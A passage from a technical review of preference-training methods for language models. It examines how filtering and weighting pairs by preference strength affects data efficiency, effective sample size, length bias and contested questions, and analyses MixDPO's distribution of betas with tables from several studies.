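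Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It made training more stable for one weak model. When Gemma 2B was trained to avoid harmful answers, with a safety model as judge, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs because some runs collapsed, but stayed almost unchanged with active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their result also doesn't contradict the filtering studies, because active selection chooses pairs before they are labelled and so can't exclude those with a large implicit gap in the wrong direction. In *Less is More*, a model learned such pairs quickly but became much worse as a result.

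The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the efficiency claims. In *Less is More*, near-ties taught the model less than the same number of random pairs, and in Pang and colleagues' equal-sized samples the win rate also fell as the recorded gap shrank. Removing near-ties, or pairs that are hard for held-out models, can shorten a training run. The claim that one selected pair replaces ten or twenty others is much less secure, because it rests on comparing a selected subset with a full dataset trained under fixed settings. ODPO's results don't clearly show whether offsets improve data efficiency either, since its advantage clearly grew with scarcer data only in the toxicity experiment.

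The results also give little support to weights that keep rising with the recorded gap. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a weight that rose from zero and levelled off at a gap of about three standard deviations would fit the win rates better than one proportional to the gap. A proportional weight would be largest for pairs that include the worst response. Milder weights may not reproduce any of the gains from filtering, because a near-tie with a weight of 1 still trains the model, even beside a decisive pair with a weight of 3, whereas a filter removes it.

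## Which examples dominate once pairs are weighted

Weighting pairs is a softer form of filtering, because it changes how much a model learns from each pair. Weighting by preference strength may therefore help for reasons that have little to do with strength. The pairs with large weights might have higher-quality chosen responses, cover different topics or contain longer text than the rest. Testing this explanation requires measuring how much the weights concentrate training on a few pairs, then examining what those pairs contain.

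### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would average out random noise as well as the weighted set does. For weights w, it is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each pair has independent noise with variance s², a weighted average has variance s² · (sum of w²) / (sum of w)², while an ordinary average of n pairs has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective size.

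Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 5 and the rest have 0.5. The weights add up to 500 + 450 = 950, so those 100 pairs carry about 53% of the total. The squared weights add up to 2,725, and 950² / 2,725 is about 331. Training on this set takes as much compute as training on any 1,000 pairs, but it averages out noise only as well as 331 equally weighted pairs would.

The formula for effective size assumes that all pairs are equally noisy, so a small effective size does not always mean a noisier average. If the noise in the other 900 pairs has ten times the variance, these weights make the average 42% less variable than equal weights would.

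Even without pair weights, DPO also concentrates training on some pairs. Suppose half the pairs are decisive and have reached u = 2, and half are near-ties at u = 0.3. The sigmoid factors then reduce the effective size to 76% of the data. Tripling the weight of the decisive pairs raises the effective size to 99%, because the weight offsets DPO's shift towards near-ties. At the start of training, when the factors are equal, the same weights lower the effective size from 100% to 80%.

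In very long runs, influence becomes extremely concentrated in a few pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) added up each pair's influence while GPT-2 models trained on 100 dialogue pairs for up to 1,000 passes. A few "support pairs" kept gaining influence after the others had stopped, especially in the larger model. Ordinary runs last only a few passes, so the effect is probably much milder.

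Shuffling the weights, the control described earlier, leaves the effective size unchanged, so it can separate the effect of concentrating weight on fewer examples from the effect of which examples receive it. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted single responses instead of pairs and shuffled the weights among the responses to each prompt. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the real weights increased the separation between preferred and rejected responses more than any of ten shuffles did. The weights' connection to human preference therefore mattered, at least for learning the preferences. All forty shuffles also made the models worse at predicting human-written responses than equal weights did, as one would expect if concentration itself harms prediction.

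### Most gaps are small

*Less is More* reports that gaps cluster around zero in Reddit summaries, Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. This held for a reward model's scores, implicit gaps and a measure based on how predictable each response is. Pang and colleagues count 18,653 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with gaps below 1 and 30,653 with gaps below 1.5. Elsewhere in their paper, they put about half the pairs below 1, possibly because that figure includes gaps of exactly 1.

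Because so many gaps are small, weights that rise with the gap put much of the training on a minority of pairs. If gaps followed an exponential distribution, where larger gaps are steadily rarer, weighting by the square root of the gap would reduce the effective sample size to 79% of the data, and the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps would carry 20% of the weight. Weighting by the gap itself, as GapPO does, would reduce the effective sample size to 50% and give those pairs 33% of the weight.

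The choice of judge affects which pairs fall in that tenth. *Less is More* selected the pairs with the largest gap under one reward model, then scored them with another that did about equally well on a standard benchmark. Many of the pairs were ambiguous under the second model's scores. Recorded and implicit gaps also barely correlate, so two developers who both "weight by the gap" may be training on largely different data.

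### Near-ties become more common as models improve

Meta collected the preference data for *Llama 2* in 14 batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses as training progressed. Over the batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to people finding it harder to choose between two good responses. But over the same period, Meta also hired more annotators and asked them to write increasingly difficult prompts.

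A rule with a fixed threshold therefore keeps a smaller share of each new batch. The number of pairs it keeps can still grow if the batches get larger, and Meta's grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

The amount of data also shrinks when the number of prompts stays about the same. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice is DPO repeated in rounds. In each round, the model being trained writes five responses to every prompt. GPT-4o, the teacher, adds a sixth and rates them all from 0 to 6. A response rated 5 or more can be the chosen one, and the rejected one usually has to score at least two points lower.

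Under this rule, Mistral 7B produced 63,978 new pairs in the first round, 50,911 in the second and 27,261 in the third. The paper's percentages imply a similar fall for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 49,000 to 21,000. Mistral's average rating rose from 3.48 to 4.13 over the same rounds, so fewer of its responses were bad enough to reject. But each round used different prompts, which may explain part of the fall. Developers could keep a fixed percentage of pairs instead, but then the gaps they accept would shrink each round.

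### Raising the required gap

In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap from one point to five:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected response | Chosen response from the teacher | Both responses from the trained model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 30.5% | 53.0% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 30.0% | 46.4% | 37.7% |
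| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 37.6% | 35.2% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 38.1% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 35.2% | 14.0% | 38.1% |

The win rate barely changed, although the largest set had 82 times as many pairs as the smallest. All five models did better than the starting model, which scored 31.7%.

Raising the minimum gap changed the content of the data much more than the win rate. At a gap of one, most pairs compared two of the trained model's own responses. At a gap of five, only a seventh did, and the teacher's response was rejected in half of the pairs. It is odd for GPT-4o to rate its own response that low, so some of these pairs may come from failed responses or rating errors. The rule was meant to select clear preferences, but it also changed whose writing the model learned to imitate and avoid.

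The average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so the larger gaps came almost entirely from worse rejected responses. The flat win rates fit the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that making bad rejected responses even worse adds little. They also show no sign that very large gaps cause the harm Xiao and colleagues found when they paired each prompt's highest-scoring response with its lowest-scoring one.

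However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the gap, because the sets also differed in size. With batches of 32, one pass takes about 57 updates for the smallest set and up to about 4,600 for the largest, though the researchers capped each round at 2,000. They didn't compare against random subsets of the same size, and they ran each setting only once. A run of the full method with the same two-point minimum but different training code scored 43.9%, six points above its counterpart in the table, which is a larger difference than any between the five settings. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so responses may have won partly by sounding like GPT-4o.

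### Longer responses and easier topics

Weighting can create a length bias that the labels don't have. Suppose the better response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, and the true score gap is always 2 points. A judge that adds one point to the longer response records a gap of 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. Every label is still correct, but weighting by the recorded gap puts 75% of the weight on pairs where the longer response won.

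Preference datasets differ in how much length matters. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with length at 0.31, and it picked the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a smaller difference in another dataset, with averages of 956 and 940 characters. Averages like these can hide a stronger effect among the pairs with the largest score gaps, as in the example above, where the average difference in length is zero.

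A preference for longer responses is not always a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. Giving the strongest preferences more weight could make that problem worse.

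*Less is More* ran three rounds of DPO on newly written responses, using either every pair or the quarter that its selection rule ranked highest. After the third round, models trained on the selected quarter wrote slightly shorter responses than models trained on every pair. The lengths were 2,565 against 2,736 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, and 2,774 against 2,860 for the instruction-tuned version. In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, responses also got shorter as the minimum gap rose. Both results may be due to fewer updates, since repeated rounds of DPO tend to lengthen responses.

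Selecting pairs by implicit gap alone may be riskier, because the gap is a sum over tokens and can grow with response length. In Pang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs with the largest implicit gaps, had a raw win rate of 30.4% but a length-controlled rate of 8.9%. DPO's rates were 16.8% and 9.4%. Selective DPO's large drop after length adjustment suggests that its answers were much longer, although the drop was small on Mistral 7B.

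Length is only part of the explanation, though. Qi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the longest tenth of pairs did better than one trained on a random tenth, but clearly worse than one trained on the tenth with the smallest implicit gaps. Dividing the gaps by length before choosing pairs did not help.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, try to remove length bias before they select pairs. They train small reward models on pairs balanced more evenly between wins for the longer response and wins for the shorter one, and subtract from the reward difference a penalty proportional to the difference in length. The penalty may do little by itself, because the reward model is trained with the penalty included and can learn to offset it by scoring longer responses higher.

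There is less evidence about which topics dominate, but safety is a likely one. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs where the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was not, but on only 56.9% of pairs where both were safe and 59.9% where both were unsafe. If its score gaps are also largest on safe-against-unsafe pairs, weighting by them would concentrate training on those pairs, which made up 18% of the safety data. The model would learn to avoid obvious harm but learn less about which of two safe responses is more useful. Filtering pairs can similarly change a model's skills, as when Selective DPO halved Mistral's score on school maths problems.

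### Contested questions

Two responses can have similar average scores but differ greatly on individual qualities. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness, and another scores 3 and 5. Their averages are 3.5 and 4, so the gap is only 0.5, even though the pair shows how the two qualities should trade off. Zhang and colleagues found explicit conflicts between such qualities in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback. Their method keeps pairs on which the ratings agree, because they assume that conflicts come mainly from poor data. Where a conflict reflects a real trade-off, the method discards evidence about how to resolve it.

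Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error, such as conflicting values, so low agreement may mean that a question is contested. If 60% of people prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer the other, geometric averaging multiplies the pair's starting coefficient by 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2, so the pair has a fifth of the influence it would have if everyone agreed.

There is a good case for giving less weight to pairs that divide annotators. A single label on such a pair records the view of whichever annotator happened to see it, and full weight would push the model towards that view as if it were settled. If annotators are evenly split, the best implicit reward gap is zero anyway. A lower weight limits the harm from an arbitrary label without requiring anyone to decide whose values should win.

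A model can still favour one side of a contested question when contested pairs get little weight. The reference model may already favour that side, and training then does little to change that bias. Pairs on other topics can also shift the model's answers, because they change the same parameters. If training on decisive pairs makes cautious answers more likely, it may do so on contested questions too. Unlike a weight of zero, a soft label based on the vote would pull the model back towards the actual split.

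Weights can change which of two answers ranks higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when users disagree, DPO ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives that appear in the dataset. In one example with three answers, raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's ranking of the other two. The reversal happens even with unlimited comparisons. Doubling the weight of pairs that contain the third answer would have much the same effect as making it more common.

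### Preference strength as a distribution

Imai, Heydari and colleagues' *MixDPO*, unrelated to Pang and colleagues' method of the same name, is meant for data from people who differ in how strongly they feel. It replaces DPO's fixed beta with a distribution of betas:

loss = −log( average of σ(β · h) over the distribution of β )

Here h is the implicit gap before multiplication by beta. Beta measures how sharply a person's choices respond to differences in quality, and choices are closer to random when it is small. The method learns one distribution for the whole dataset while training the model, and it needs no strength ratings or information about who gave each label.

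According to the paper, the method automatically gives less weight to ambiguous or weak preferences. The formula supports this only indirectly. At the start, h is zero for every pair, so every pair has the same coefficient, half the average beta. Later, the coefficient depends only on h. The next table compares DPO at β = 0.1 with a simple distribution in which beta is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15:

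| Implicit gap at β = 0.1 | DPO coefficient | Coefficient with two betas |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.098 | 0.046 |
| −2 | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

MixDPO mainly reduces the influence of labels the model contradicts, by about half. A weak preference gets less weight only if the model ends up predicting the opposite, and a strong preference that the model contradicts loses weight in the same way. MixDPO is therefore closer to methods that discount suspicious labels than to methods that weight pairs by preference strength.

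The paper compares two types of distribution, log-normal and gamma, with DPO. PRISM contains the judgements of over 1,500 people, many on controversial topics, and Community Alignment covers several cultures. Anthropic's dialogue data serves as a more uniform comparison. The table gives length-controlled win rates against each model's version before preference training:

| Data and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
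|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 50.4% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 36.9% | 41.8% | 46.3% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 66.5% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 72.0% | 56.9% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.1% | 73.8% | 52.8% |

The log-normal version did better than DPO in five of the six cases, though with 425 test prompts several of the differences are small enough to be chance. The gamma version had the largest gains on PRISM but scored 12 to 18 points below DPO on Anthropic's data. The researchers argue that the distribution narrows when people's preferences are uniform, which would make the method behave like DPO and so can't explain a drop that large. The average beta also fell during training on Anthropic's data, while DPO kept a beta of 0.1, so some of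 the gains and losses may come from the different average rather than the variation in beta.

On PRISM with Pythia, the method also widened the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses for every demographic group in the comparison. This is encouraging, because under DPO the education groups with the fewest annotators tended to have the smallest gaps. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a better fit to a group's views, since a method can widen every gap just by moving the model further from where it started.

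The MixDPO paper acknowledges that the method assumes a shared idea of quality and models only how strongly people respond to it. It can't represent two groups that want opposite answers. If the model sides with the majority, the minority's labels contradict it and lose influence. This effect is modest when a pair has many labels. For an 80-to-20 split, the two-beta example still predicts 80% at its best fit, but it moves h about 13% further towards the majority's answer than DPO does.
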